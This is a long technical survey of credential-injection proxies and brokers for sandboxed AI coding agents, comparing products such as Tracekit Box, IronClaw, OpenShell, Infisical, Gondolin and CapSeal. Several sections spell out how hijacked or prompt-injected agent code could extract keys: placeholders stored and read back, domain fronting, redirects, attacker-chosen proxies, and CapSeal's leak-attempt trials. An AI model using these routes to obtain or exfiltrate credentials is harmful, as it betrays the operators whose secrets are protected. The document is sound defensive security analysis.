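Infisical's Agent Proxy has a root CA for each customer organisation. Infisical says that the root's private key never leaves the company and that the root signs an intermediate CA for the proxy to use. Every agent machine in the organisation trusts the same root, so theft of the root's key would affect much more than one sandbox.

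Tracekit Box also makes a CA for each box and adds a name constraint, a field in the CA's certificate that limits it to issuing certificates for the hosts to which the operator has bound a secret. Someone who stole the CA's private key could impersonate a bound host, such as api.github.com, to programs in that box, but a client that enforces name constraints would reject a forged certificate for any other site. The constraint adds little overhead and seems worth copying wherever the operator knows the hosts in advance.

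Many programs don't use the operating system's list of trusted CAs, so they have to be configured separately to trust the CA. Infisical says its wrapper for starting an agent sets six environment variables, including ones for Node.js, Python, curl, Git and Deno. According to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*, HTTPS interception is off by default for ordinary containers. The developer has to install the CA each time the container starts, because it doesn't exist before then and so can't be built into the image. For Sandboxes, Cloudflare turns interception on and tries to configure common programs to trust the CA.

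Some clients refuse the proxy's certificate regardless, because they pin certificates. They accept only particular certificates or keys for a site, usually ones their developers built in. Pinning protects the client from a rogue CA, but it blocks an operator's proxy as well as an attacker's. The operator can exempt the site from interception, but then the proxy can't add the credential, and the client would need the real credential inside the sandbox.

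It makes sense to intercept as little as possible. By default, Tracekit Box decrypts connections only to bound hosts, so a client that pins certificates for some other service keeps working. An optional setting decrypts connections to every allowed HTTPS host, but Ghosh warns that it breaks clients that pin certificates. The default doesn't help a pinned client whose own service needs the injected key.

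Tracekit Box also refuses clients that encrypt the server name, because it must see the name to check it. It supports only HTTP/1.1 on connections it decrypts. On connections to bound hosts, it refuses WebSockets, which some services use for continuous two-way communication.

If a sandbox sends plain HTTP to the proxy, the proxy doesn't need to intercept HTTPS. Cloudflare considers this safe because the handler runs on the same machine. However, its sample handlers copy the request without changing the address, so if agent code requested the HTTP version of a site, they would add the key and send it across the internet unencrypted. Cloudflare mentions that a handler can upgrade such requests to HTTPS. Any handler that adds a credential ought to do so or refuse the request.

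### Which requests get a key, and which secrets stay inside

Products that advertise injection often apply it to only part of an agent's traffic. IronClaw, for example, has two injection paths that cover different things.

IronClaw's WebAssembly tools use the more complete method, in which the host makes each web request for the tool. The tool's developer declares in advance which servers and secrets it may use. IronClaw can add the secret as a bearer token, as Basic authentication, in a custom header or in the URL, and it requires HTTPS by default. It doesn't need to intercept TLS, because the tool hands its request to the host before the request is encrypted.

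Programs in IronClaw's Docker containers send web requests through a proxy. According to the documentation, the proxy injects credentials only for "HTTP (not HTTPS - by design)"; for HTTPS it only provides a tunnel. In the source code of version 0.4.0, the proxy adds the credential to a plain HTTP request and forwards it unencrypted to the same address, so the key crosses the network in readable form. This might be acceptable for a service on the same machine, but not for a public API.

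In that version, the proxy copies the container's own headers before it adds the credential and doesn't remove an existing Authorization header, so a service may receive two. When the proxy can't find a secret, it logs a warning and sends the request without the credential. Sandbox0 blocks such requests by default, on the reasoning that a clear failure is easier to diagnose than a confusing rejection from the service.

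A container that needs to call api.github.com must therefore get a token some other way. IronClaw gives each job a temporary token for its internal interface, and the documentation lists "credential grants scoped to specific secrets" among that interface's features. This suggests that a job can obtain some real secrets, although the documentation doesn't explain how.

OpenShell also handles credentials in two ways. For model calls through inference.local, the router on the host adds the model provider's key, so the agent doesn't need it. For other services, the operator attaches stored credentials, which OpenShell calls providers, when creating a sandbox. NVIDIA says a GitHub provider puts the variables GITHUB_TOKEN and GH_TOKEN into the sandbox and removes them when the sandbox is deleted.

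NVIDIA's descriptions conflict on whether those variables expose the real credentials to the agent. In March 2026, NVIDIA wrote that the agent receives credentials as environment variables. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level*, updated in June, says that agents never see the real keys, but also that each provider type injects variables into the sandbox. Its closing claim covers only managed model calls. An operator should print GITHUB_TOKEN inside a test sandbox to check, and assume that it holds the real token until then.

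Infisical's current product is Agent Vault, which is still in preview. Infisical (2026) describes an earlier, open-source Agent Vault from April, followed by Agent Proxy in July. The company has since deprecated Agent Proxy in favour of the new Agent Vault, which adds credentials as headers or substitutes them for placeholders. An operator can limit each credential to certain methods and paths, and choose whether to block requests to unlisted hosts or let them through without a credential. Infisical's *Agent Vault* also lists databases and SSH servers.

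The agent needs a session token to use the proxy. Operators choose when the token expires, from 30 minutes to never. As with a phantom token, anyone who steals a copy and can reach the proxy can use it, so a token that never expires loses much of the protection that injection provides. By default, revoking a token takes effect within about a minute.

With Agent Proxy, Infisical can create short-lived credentials on demand. Infisical warns that if the agent's own identity has permission to create them, the agent can bypass the proxy and get the credential directly. When the proxy runs separately, the wrapper by default refuses to start an agent with that permission.

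Infisical claims that nothing in the agent's environment or files contains a real credential. That can be true only of credentials that the user has moved into Infisical and deleted elsewhere. The company also says that Agent Vault does not sandbox the agent, so the agent can still read an SSH key or an old .env file on the same machine.

Tracekit Box deals with leftover files more thoroughly. When it copies a project into the VM, it leaves out files whose names usually indicate credentials, such as .env, .npmrc and SSH keys. It also refuses to start if any copied file contains a secret that the operator has registered. An unregistered token in a file with an ordinary name would pass both checks.

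| Design | Requests that get a credential | Other traffic | Secrets that can still enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronClaw, WebAssembly tools | Web requests to declared hosts | No other network access | None through this path |
| IronClaw, containers | Plain HTTP only | HTTPS to allowed hosts, without injection | A job token and possibly granted secrets |
| Cloudflare outbound Workers | HTTP and intercepted HTTPS on ports 80 and 443, where a handler adds a key | Direct or denied, depending on settings | Any that the developer puts in the sandbox |
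| NVIDIA OpenShell | Model calls to inference.local | Subject to network policy | Provider variables such as GITHUB_TOKEN |
| Infisical Agent Vault | Requests through the proxy to listed services | Passed or blocked by policy | A session token, plus anything else on the machine |
| Tracekit Box | Requests to bound hosts with the placeholder in the right header | Allowed hosts, without injection | Unregistered secrets in ordinary files |

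These designs also differ in how long a credential stays available. OpenShell fixes the set of providers when it creates a sandbox, so nobody can add one later, but a token the agent needs only for the first minute stays available for the whole session. Cloudflare lets a developer attach the GitHub handler while the agent downloads its code and remove it before the agent starts reading untrusted material. Because the token was never inside the sandbox, there is nothing to revoke there after the handler is removed.

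## Signed requests, SSH and brokered actions

A proxy that replaces placeholders works only if the secret appears in the request as readable text, somewhere the proxy searches. The secrets tool fnox replaces text only in HTTP headers on HTTPS connections to port 443, according to its *Credential proxy* documentation. Coding agents also use Git, call Amazon's cloud, query databases and log in to servers over SSH. Git encodes the secret before sending it, and several of the others never send it.

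### Git encodes the token

Git's Basic authentication encodes credentials in base64, so a proxy that searches for a verbatim placeholder won't find it. BoxLite, a sandbox for agent code, uses such a proxy, so its documentation warns users that a placeholder in a clone URL won't work.

Searching for the encoded placeholder as well would be unreliable. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so the token's encoding depends on the username and colon before it. For example, ab:KEY becomes YWI6S0VZ and x:KEY becomes eDpLRVk=, with KEY encoded differently in each.

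The trusted host can instead decode the username and password in the header, replace the placeholder and encode the result again. Gondolin, a sandbox that runs agent code in a virtual machine, does this, according to its *Secrets Handling* documentation. In an example from *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, the host encodes the real token and supplies the finished header. BoxLite's workaround is to have Git send the placeholder unencoded in an extra header, but then every Git command needs the right option. Decoding or supplying the header on the host seems better, since an ordinary "git clone" then works.

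Ganesan proposes a Git credential helper, a program that Git calls when it needs a password. This keeps the token off the disk. However, the helper gives the token to Git, which is agent code when the agent starts it.

### AWS signs every request

Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives each client a key ID, which isn't secret, and a secret access key. The client never sends the secret key. It uses the key to sign each request, and AWS documents the procedure, Signature Version 4, as follows:

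1. The client writes the request in a standard form, consisting of the method, path, sorted query parameters, headers, the names of the signed headers, and a SHA-256 hash of the body. It then hashes the whole text.
2. It builds a "string to sign" from the algorithm's name, the time, the scope (date, region and service) and the hash from step 1.
3. It derives a signing key from the secret key. Each stage uses HMAC, a hash that nobody can compute without the key.
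4. It computes the signature and puts it in the Authorization header with the key ID, the scope and the names of the signed headers.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are:

```
DateKey    = HMAC("AWS4" + SecretKey, Date)
RegionKey  = HMAC(DateKey, Region)
ServiceKey = HMAC(RegionKey, Service)
SigningKey = HMAC(ServiceKey, "aws4_request")
Signature  = Hex(HMAC(SigningKey, StringToSign))
```

AWS recomputes the signature with its own copy of the secret and compares the two. A signature made with a placeholder key would fail, so the trusted side has to replace it with one made with the real key.

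According to NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing*, the AWS software inside OpenShell's sandbox signs requests with placeholder keys. The proxy then decrypts each request, removes the signature and signs it again with the real keys. Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin* describes the same method for another credential proxy. It also covers storage services that copied Amazon's protocol, such as Cloudflare R2.

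OpenShell and Varlock differ in who chooses the region and service a request is signed for. In OpenShell, the operator sets the service in the policy, and the region comes from the policy or the server's hostname. Varlock's plugin reads both from the placeholder signature, which agent code wrote, and accepts any region and service unless the operator lists the permitted ones. Varlock's example binds the key to every address under amazonaws.com and lists the permitted services. An operator who uses the same binding should also list the services.

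Re-signing has limits that replacing a header doesn't. The proxy must hold the whole body before it can include the body's hash in the signature, and OpenShell limits such bodies to 10 MiB. For larger uploads, it can sign the headers alone and mark the body as unsigned. Neither OpenShell nor Varlock can re-sign uploads in which the client signs each chunk separately. According to Varlock, current AWS software uses a streaming format for storage uploads by default, which Varlock's proxy blocks until the developer changes a setting. The proxy also blocks pre-signed URLs, which carry the signature in the address.

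A signed request is much less useful to a thief than a bearer credential. The signature covers the host, path and time, so a copy can at most repeat the same request for a short while. AWS SigV4 Proxy, for example, signs whatever request arrives and forwards it to the host that the request names. If agent code names the wrong host, that host receives a signature for its own hostname, which AWS would not accept, whereas a bearer credential sent there would be exposed.

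### Client certificates and database logins

Some services request a client certificate during the TLS handshake. The client proves that it owns the certificate by signing a record of the handshake with its private key. A proxy that intercepts TLS has separate handshakes with the agent and the service, so the agent's signature from the first is invalid in the second. The trusted side must therefore terminate the agent's TLS connection and present the certificate on its own connection to the service, using a private key that stays on the host. A proxy that already intercepts TLS is well placed to do this. Gondolin's host, for instance, decrypts each request and resends it with its own HTTP client, which is where the certificate would belong.

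Database logins vary. Redis accepts a password as text, and Sandbox0's proxy can send the login command itself. PostgreSQL normally uses a challenge, in which the server sends random data and the client returns a proof computed from that data and the password. As with AWS, the secret itself is never sent, so the proxy can't substitute it into the agent's traffic. The trusted side must instead log in to the database on its own connection and then relay the agent's queries.

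Gondolin supports PostgreSQL only through a raw tunnel to an address the operator chooses, according to its *SDK* documentation. The host forwards bytes without reading them or replacing secrets, so the agent needs a real database password. The documentation recommends using short-lived credentials with few privileges for such services.

In August 2026, Infisical directed users to a separate access product for databases and servers, and used its HTTP proxy for web services. The current preview of Agent Vault combines the two. Infisical says its proxy handles the login for database and SSH clients and logs every SQL statement and SSH command. To log them, it would have to terminate the agent's connection at the proxy or otherwise read the traffic.

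### Logging in over SSH

An SSH client and server first agree on encryption keys, and the server proves its identity with its host key. The client then signs a message containing an identifier for that session, so the signature can't be used in any other session. To log in on the agent's behalf, a proxy has to act as the server towards the agent and as the client towards the real server.

Gondolin's *Network Stack* describes this arrangement. SSH connections don't include the server's name as TLS connections usually do, so Gondolin answers the agent's DNS lookups with a different made-up address for each name. When the agent connects, Gondolin uses that address to identify the server. The host checks that the server is on the allowlist, verifies the server's host key and logs in with a private key that never enters the virtual machine. The agent can run individual commands but can't open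 an interactive shell or use sftp, the SSH file-transfer service.

That is enough for Git, which fetches or pushes over SSH by running a command on the server that includes the repository's name. Gondolin lets the operator supply a function that accepts or refuses each command, for example to limit the agent to certain repositories. Fetching and pushing use different commands, so the function could also give an agent read-only access to a repository.

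A simpler option leaves the SSH client in the sandbox and gives it a signing service. terok's *ssh_agent* does this for containers. It uses the standard protocol of the SSH helper described earlier, reads private keys from the host's disk and returns signatures. The container must present a phantom token first. Ordinary SSH software, including interactive shells, works without changes.

The drawback is that the signature authorises a login before any commands are sent. The client and server encrypt those commands with keys that the signing service doesn't have, so it can't see or restrict them. Debian's *ssh-agent-filter*, an older tool for people who forward their keys to servers they don't trust, limits which keys those servers can use and can ask the user to confirm, but the user still approves the login without knowing what will happen in it.

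### Proxies, signing services and typed actions

These systems all keep the secret outside the sandbox, but they leave the agent with very different powers.

| What the agent can use | What it supplies | What the trusted side can limit | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| General proxy | A complete request | Destination, size and rate, sometimes method and path | Anything the key permits within those limits |
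| Signing service | Data to sign | Which key signs, and sometimes for which server | Anything the signature authorises |
| Typed action | Values for a predefined operation | The operation and each of its values | That operation, with any permitted values |

Maiti's sidecar is a general proxy. Maiti points out that an attacker who takes over the agent gets the proxy's interface rather than the keys. That is an improvement, but if the proxy holds a GitHub token and forwards any well-formed GitHub request, the attacker can still use it to act on GitHub.

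The danger of a signing service depends on what its signatures cover. An SSH signature covers a login, and therefore everything the account may do on that server, while an AWS signature covers one request. A service that receives the whole AWS request can refuse it based on its method or path, as OpenShell's policies can. A service that received only the string to sign could not check these, because that string contains only a hash of the request.

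Ganesan's design for a new kind of agent login puts more into the signed data. Each signature covers the service's identity, the action, a counter and a hash of the "mandate", a person's signed statement of which actions are permitted. The runtime that owns the network connection supplies the service's identity, so the model can't choose it. If an action needs approval, a person signs that exact action, and the approval can't cover another one. The receiving service must check all this, and existing services don't. Ganesan hasn't yet built a full implementation.

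*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) addresses a different weakness in signing services, which normally have no information about why an agent requested a signature. In this design, the session includes the user's exact prompt, fixed before the agent reads any outside material. The agent can't change the prompt later, even if a malicious README contains instructions to do so. Something still has to judge whether a particular signature serves the user's instruction, which is harder than comparing two strings.

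### CapSeal in six stages

CapSeal, the system Jin and colleagues propose, uses typed actions. The agent asks a broker on the same machine for a capability, meaning permission to perform one narrowly described operation, and the broker performs the operation itself. Jin and colleagues built a prototype in Rust that appears to the agent as a set of MCP tools. Suppose an agent wants to send a prompt to a model provider:

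1. **Registration.** The agent's side connects to the broker through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on one machine. The broker gets the identity of the calling process from the operating system, so agent code can't simply claim another identity, and opens a session.
2. **Capability request.** The agent names the stored secret OPENAI_API_KEY and asks to use it for POST requests to /v1/chat/completions on api.example.com, with a body that follows a named schema.
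3. **Policy evaluation.** The broker grants the request, refuses it or requires further approval. An operator can delegate the decision to an external policy server, and the broker refuses if that server doesn't respond.
4. **Invocation.** The broker has given the agent a handle, which works only in this session. The agent returns it with the request body, a rising sequence number, a random value for one use and a timestamp. These let the broker reject repeated or stale messages. The broker also checks the handle's expiry and how many calls remain.
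5. **Mediated execution.** The broker checks the request against the capability, adds the key, sends the request and removes credentials from the response.
6. **Audit export.** The broker produces a proof from its log, in which cryptographic links between entries expose later changes.

For HTTP, the broker checks the method, host and path, then the size of the body and the names of the headers. It rejects an Authorization header from the agent, which also stops it from uploading files with an attacker's token. The broker then compares the body with the schema, a list of permitted fields and their types. If the body doesn't match, the broker refuses the request before using the key.

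A schema restricts the form of a request much better than its content. The message field of a chat request has to accept arbitrary text, which could be the contents of a private file. A schema protects better when the operation is something like closing a numbered ticket, because the fields leave little room for other data.

For SSH, the capability fixes the server, the user and the beginning of the command. It also limits the number of arguments and the size of the output, and forbids forwarding. The broker compares the server's host key with one stored in the capability, so it won't send the command to an impostor using the right hostname. In Jin and colleagues' sample request, the stored value is only "ssh-ed25519", a key type that many servers use. They may have shortened it, but a real deployment needs the key itself or its fingerprint.

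Jin and colleagues considered a signing service for SSH and rejected it. They argue that a forwarded SSH helper or a reusable signing interface still gives the agent a powerful channel whose misuse is hard to limit, and that its safety depends on forwarding restrictions that are hard to enforce as a session proceeds. Their argument is stronger for commands than for destinations, because OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, can restrict a key in its helper to named servers but not to particular commands. A server's administrator can tie a key to a single command, but an operator who uses someone else's server seldom has that option, so a broker that runs the command itself is more dependable.

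Software that expects a forwarded SSH helper has to change to work with CapSeal, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. Git also exchanges large amounts of data with the command it runs on the server, which fits poorly with a broker that returns a short output (2,048 bytes in the sample). Gondolin's design suits Git better, while CapSeal's suits jobs with short output, such as checking whether a service is running.

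CapSeal's protection also depends on the policy in stage 3. The agent writes the scope in its own request, so a hijacked agent can ask for a broad one. If the policy approves whatever the agent requests, CapSeal adds steps but restricts the agent no more than a general proxy would.

### What CapSeal's tests measured

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines, B1 and B2, which they describe only as systems that hold the secret directly. They tested HTTP and SSH each with a legitimate task, a prompt that tried to make the agent reveal the key, and a prompt that tried to make it use the key outside its permitted scope. Scripts ran the trials with fixed prompts over real HTTP and SSH connections to local servers.

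| Outcome, as a share of trials | B1 | B2 | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP key leaked | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| SSH key leaked | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorized use succeeded, HTTP | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorized use succeeded, SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate HTTP and SSH tasks completed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The HTTP leakage result is the only one that separates CapSeal from the baselines. It confirms that the prototype kept the key out of what the agent could see, as the design should guarantee. The baselines failed every trial, but this is weaker evidence about ordinary agents, because the trials were scripted and used fixed prompts, some of which a real model might refuse.

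The unauthorized-use test shows no benefit from CapSeal, since the baselines also scored zero. Perhaps they never attempted the forbidden action, or the servers rejected it. The 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.037 corresponds to about 100 trials for each combination of system and protocol, but more trials of the same kind wouldn't help. The test needs a baseline in which the forbidden request succeeds. This gap is serious because CapSeal's main advantage over a general proxy is that it limits what the agent can do with a key, and a general proxy would also have prevented the HTTP leak.

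The latency test used different comparisons. One was direct execution without a broker, and the other two were simplified reconstructions of CaMeL, a design against prompt injection, and ClawKeeper, which protects OpenClaw agents. Jin and colleagues measured each system 500 times per protocol.

| System | HTTP median | HTTP 95th percentile | SSH median | SSH 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
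| Direct | 0.160 ms | 0.201 ms | 7.470 ms | 9.954 ms |
| CaMeL-style | 0.392 ms | 0.457 ms | 7.795 ms | 9.871 ms |
| ClawKeeper-style | 0.896 ms | 1.026 ms | 8.421 ms | 10.442 ms |
| CapSeal | 0.309 ms | 0.351 ms | 7.678 ms | 10.500 ms |

CapSeal added a median of 0.149 ms to an HTTP request and 0.208 ms to an SSH command. Jin and colleagues call it the fastest of the three mediated systems, which is true for HTTP but, for SSH, only at the median. At the 95th percentile, CapSeal's SSH time was the highest of the four, including direct execution. Those 95th-percentile differences are small, and the CaMeL-style system was faster than direct execution, so they may be noise.

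The SSH figures exclude key exchange and login because each round reused an open connection. A broker that opened a new connection for every command would take longer. Even so, the checks themselves take very little time compared with a model's response. The larger burden of typed actions is probably writing a schema or command template for everything the agent needs to do.

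## Tying a secret to one host and one place in the request

A proxy that adds a GitHub token has to be sure that the request is going to GitHub. Comparing one name with a list isn't enough, because an HTTPS request identifies its destination in several places:

- the host that the proxy checked against the secret's bound hosts
- the server that the proxy dialled
- the host named in the TLS handshake, which the server's certificate must cover
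- the host named inside the HTTP request

Adding the credential is safe only if all of these refer to the same host. They can differ because agent code can often influence each one separately, and different parts of the proxy may handle them.

The simplest protection is to give the agent no choice over where a secret is sent. *Improving a Coding Agent Harness* (2026), a developer's account of a small coding agent, describes a broker that stores each secret with one domain. The agent names a target, and the broker rejects the request if the target doesn't match that domain. The broker then connects to the stored domain rather than the requested one, so the secret would still go to the right server even if the check had a bug. A general proxy can't do this as easily, because agent code uses it to reach many hosts.

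### The server the proxy dials

DNS rebinding works against a proxy that looks up a name once to check the address and again to connect. Whoever controls the name can return a harmless address the first time and a different one the second. Tracekit Box looks up the name once and connects to the address it checked. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a Linux sandbox for agent code. The sandbox looks up every permitted name when it starts and keeps those addresses for the whole run. That also prevents rebinding, but a long-running sandbox could fail to reach a service that moves to a new address.

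The address check can also fail, because the same address can be written in several ways. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated and often malformed inputs, found one such mistake in Tracekit Box. When an operator blocked a range of IPv6 addresses, the proxy still allowed the IPv4 addresses that the range covered. Ghosh has fixed this.

DNS rebinding threatens internal services more than it threatens an injected key. To get the key, an attacker would have to control DNS for the bound host, and few attackers control it for api.github.com. Tracekit Box and fnox also verify the destination's certificate, so an impostor at a new address would fail the handshake before the key was sent.

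The certificate check matters more with forced routing, where agent code chooses the address and the server name separately. A proxy that checked only the name, then forwarded the request to the agent's chosen address, would send the key to whatever server was there. Microsandbox, a virtual-machine sandbox, compares a secret's allowed hosts with both the DNS answers it has observed and the TLS identity, according to its *Secrets* documentation. Plain HTTP has no certificate to check, which is another reason not to add keys to plain HTTP requests.

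An extra proxy on the route can also receive a key. OSV's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, a library whose web-request tool can add a token configured by the operator. In versions before 0.8.2, an attacker who influenced the model might get the tool to send a request through the attacker's proxy and obtain the token. Only the operator should be able to choose the route for requests that carry credentials.

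### The host named inside the request

Many websites share front-end servers, which decrypt a request and use its Host header to decide which site it is for. In domain fronting, a client names one site in the TLS handshake and another in the Host header, and some front ends will deliver the request to the second. A proxy that checked only the TLS name could add a key for the first site to a request that went to the second.

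Tracekit Box checks the TLS server name again if the handshake makes the client resend its opening message. On connections to bound hosts, it also checks the host named in the decrypted request.

F3, which Ghosh calls the most serious of the nine flaws that fuzzing found, let a request bypass this inner check. The target of an HTTP request is normally a path such as /user, but it can also be a full web address, mainly in requests to proxies. In F3, the request went through a tunnel to a bound host, but its target was the full address of another site.

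Go's standard HTTP library parsed that address as "opaque" text with no host, so the proxy's check found no conflicting host and accepted the request. The proxy then replaced the placeholder with the real secret and sent the request on with the other site's full address as its target.

The proxy connected to the bound host and verified its certificate, so the secret would have reached the right server first. But a front end there that routed requests by the full address could have passed the secret to the other site, and Tracekit Box's signed record would still have named only the bound host. Ghosh doesn't identify a real service that would have done this, so F3 was a gap in the guarantee rather than a demonstrated theft. Tracekit Box now refuses such targets.

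The underlying mistake was to check one interpretation of the request and send another. A proxy can avoid this by building the outgoing request, including the Host header, from the fields it checked, and refusing any request it can't parse completely. One of Tracekit Box's fuzz targets tests a closely related property, that the destination receives the same path and query that the proxy checked and recorded.

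### Redirects to another site

If the agent's own client follows a redirect, the new request goes back through the proxy, which checks the new host and adds a key only if that host is also bound. Redirects are dangerous when the trusted component follows them itself, because its copy of the request already contains the real key.

OpenClaw has had this problem at least twice. According to OSV's *GHSA-6mgf-v5j7-45cr*, one of OpenClaw's request functions followed redirects to other origins (an origin is the combination of scheme, host and port) and removed only Authorization, Proxy-Authorization and two cookie headers. If a key was in another header, such as X-Api-Key or Private-Token, the function forwarded it to the new origin. Versions up to 2026.3.2 had the flaw.

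When the origin changes, the fix keeps only headers known to be harmless, such as those for content format and caching. This is safer than removing a list of sensitive headers, because a service can put its key in a header of any name.

The other case is in OSV's *CVE-2026-53840* (2026), which reports that OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.12 forwarded the operator's custom headers when a remote MCP server redirected a request to another origin. An attacker who controlled the server could collect the credentials in those headers.

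A stricter trusted component can refuse to follow redirects when a request carries a credential. It returns the redirect to the agent, whose next request then goes through every check. dvergr's *Boundary secret injection*, documentation for a sandbox written in Clojure, lists this as a possible future improvement, with rechecking each redirect as the alternative. Any recheck has to compare the scheme, host and port, because a redirect from HTTPS to HTTP on the same host would send the key unencrypted.

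When the proxy puts the real key in the query string of a web address, the server may copy that string into a redirect address. The reply could then return the key to the agent unless the proxy removes it.

### Wildcards and missing host lists

Some products let an operator bind a secret to a pattern such as *.example.com. Doing so means trusting everyone who can run a server under that domain. On a hosting platform, that might be any customer. At an ordinary company, it could be someone who has taken over a subdomain that still points to a cancelled cloud service. Either could obtain a valid certificate, so the checks on DNS, TLS and the Host header would all pass.

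The same pattern can also match different hosts in different products. In Infisical's deprecated Agent Proxy, `*.github.com` matches `api.github.com` but not `github.com` or `a.b.github.com`. In Daytona's sandboxes, a pattern of this form also matches the base domain, according to the company's *Secrets* documentation. An operator who copied a pattern from Infisical to Daytona would therefore allow more hosts than before.

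Tokenizer, a credential proxy from the cloud company Fly.io, accepts regular expressions to match allowed hosts. An unescaped dot matches any character, so a missing backslash could admit a domain that belongs to someone else.

Tracekit Box and fnox accept only exact hostnames for secrets. *Sandlock* doesn't allow wildcards in any of its network rules, because its supervisor needs a specific destination to check. Exact names seem the better default, since many APIs use only one or two hosts.

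Leaving out the host list is more dangerous than using a wildcard. Daytona makes the list optional and, without one, adds the real secret to requests for any host. It warns that sandboxed code could then send the secret to a server the code controls.

Fly.io built Tokenizer to keep keys out of a web application. *Tokenized Tokens*, its account of the design, explains that an attacker who took over the application could have sent a request through Tokenizer to a server that collected the key, so Fly.io let operators restrict each secret to certain hosts. Tokenizer's README, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, also describes this restriction as optional. Rejecting any secret that has no host list would be safer.

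A reliable test of these restrictions uses a server that the operator controls and can inspect directly. Daytona replaces real secrets in responses with the placeholder, so an echo service appears to have received only the placeholder even when it received the real key.

### Storing the key and reading it back

Even when every request goes to the right host, agent code may recover the key. Suppose the proxy replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request, and the service stores customer records. The agent could create a customer whose name is the placeholder. The service would save the real key as the name, then return it when the agent asked for the record.

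Engineers discussed this problem in *Deno Sandbox* (johnspurlock, 2026), a Hacker News thread about a sandbox that uses placeholders. ptx raised the customer-name example. mananaysiempre pointed out that some error messages repeat what the client sent, and that the same problem affects any service where the agent can set a property and read it later. tptacek, from Fly.io, called it "the big bug class" to watch for in this design. lucacasonato, from the Deno team, replied that Deno replaces placeholders only in headers. That rules out the customer-name example if the name is sent in the request body.

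A model provider's key is especially exposed if the proxy also replaces placeholders in request bodies. When an agent prints its environment variables, the placeholder becomes part of the conversation, which the harness sends to the provider in the body of its next request. Because the key is bound to the provider's host, the proxy would put the real key into the model's context, even without an attack. The model could then repeat the key, perhaps in pieces.

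microsandbox's *Sandboxes that lie about their secrets* describes another accidental case, in which monitoring software uploads a record of the agent's session with placeholders in it. The upload should succeed with the placeholders unchanged. If each key has the right host list, only the monitoring service's own key is at risk here, but a proxy that replaced it in the body would save that key in the stored record.

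Several of these proxies remove real keys from responses, which helps when the agent reads a key back through the same proxy. It doesn't help if the agent puts the placeholder in a public bug report, because the service would publish the real key and anyone could read it without going through the proxy.

### One permitted header

The operator can prevent this by restricting where the key may appear in the request. Tracekit Box binds each secret to one header, which is Authorization by default. One of its 13 end-to-end checks put the placeholder in a different header, and the proxy blocked the request. fnox requires the domain, method, path and header to all match a rule.

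Allowing any header is less strict, because services use headers for more than authentication. For example, storage services often let a client attach metadata to a file in headers, and they return that metadata when someone downloads the file. The agent could store a key in the metadata and read it back, much as in the customer-name example.

The operator should also control the format of the inserted value. GitLab's *GHSA-f28g-86hc-823q* (2023) describes a flaw in Tokenizer that let an authorised client use a format parameter to discover a secret by repeated guessing. Fly.io fixed it that year, before most of the agent products discussed here existed.

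Products handle both hosts and positions differently. Docker's *Credentials* describes custom secrets, an experimental feature that replaces a placeholder anywhere in a request to the target domain. According to BoxLite's *Secrets and security*, the product allows replacement in headers, query strings and bodies, but not in paths.

| Product | Hosts for a secret | Where the real value can go |
|---|---|---|
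| Tracekit Box | Exact names | One chosen header |
| fnox | Exact names | A chosen header, if the method and path also match |
| dvergr | Listed origins | Listed parts of the request, with bodies off by default |
| Gondolin | Names or wildcards | Headers, plus the query string if enabled |
| microsandbox | Names or wildcards | Headers, plus the query string or body if enabled |
| Daytona | Names or wildcards, or any host if there is no list | Any header, over HTTPS only |
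| Infisical's Agent Proxy | Names or wildcards | Any part of the request that the operator lists |
| BoxLite | Names or wildcards | Headers, query string and body |
| Docker's custom secrets | A target domain | Anywhere in the request |

A proxy also needs a rule for placeholders that appear in the wrong place. Daytona leaves them unchanged, while Tracekit Box refuses the request when it can read the connection. Refusing gives the operator a warning, but it could stop an innocent agent. If the agent printed the placeholder for its model key, the placeholder would stay in the conversation, and the proxy, as Ghosh describes it, would refuse each later model call that included it.

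microsandbox can pass the placeholder on, block the request or shut down the sandbox. By default its placeholders contain the environment variable's name, so passing one to a stranger reveals which credentials the sandbox has. It seems sensible to pass misplaced placeholders unchanged to bound hosts and block them elsewhere.

### Services that expect the key somewhere else

A header-only rule makes some services unusable. Daytona says its secrets can't authenticate to a service that accepts keys only in the body or query string. FRED, from Kenney and colleagues' test, is one such service. The rule also excludes Telegram's bot API.

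Docker's custom secrets are meant partly for services that take a key in the request body. Docker recommends its ordinary method, which overwrites the authentication header, whenever it works. Infisical describes the operator's choice of which parts of the request to search as the security boundary. However, permission to search the whole query string or body is still broad if the service expects the key in only one field.

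dvergr's sample configuration shows why this matters. It allows the key for Brave's search service in both the query string and a header called X-Subscription-Token. The documentation restricts which header may carry the key but gives no equivalent restriction for query parameters. Agent code could therefore put the placeholder in the search terms, and a search service may repeat those terms in its results. dvergr removes known keys from responses, but an operator whose client uses the header can avoid relying on that by turning off query substitution.

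For a service like FRED, the trusted proxy can write the key into the one query parameter the service expects, replacing any value from the agent, and leave the rest of the request alone. This keeps the main benefit of the one-header rule, although the destination may still log the full URL, including the key. The same approach works for a field in a request body, but the proxy has to parse the body, change only that field, and correct the Content-Length header. That takes more work than searching for a placeholder, and the operator has to specify the field for each service.

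## Scanning outbound requests for secrets

Host and header rules control where a registered key can go. They don't cover the other secrets that agent code can reach, so many proxies also run a leak scanner on outgoing requests. It searches the address, headers and body of each request and can change or block the request.

### What is left to find

Injection keeps the real key out of the sandbox, but other credentials are often there, usually because someone left them in a file. GitGuardian's *moltbot personal assistant goes viral and so do your secrets* describes credentials found in public repositories and container images connected with Moltbot, a personal agent since renamed OpenClaw. One credential gave full access to the cluster of machines where a fintech company hosted its Moltbot. GitGuardian emailed 38 developers, and most of the secrets still worked when the article appeared. People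 had published these files themselves, but an agent working in the same folders could also have read and sent them.

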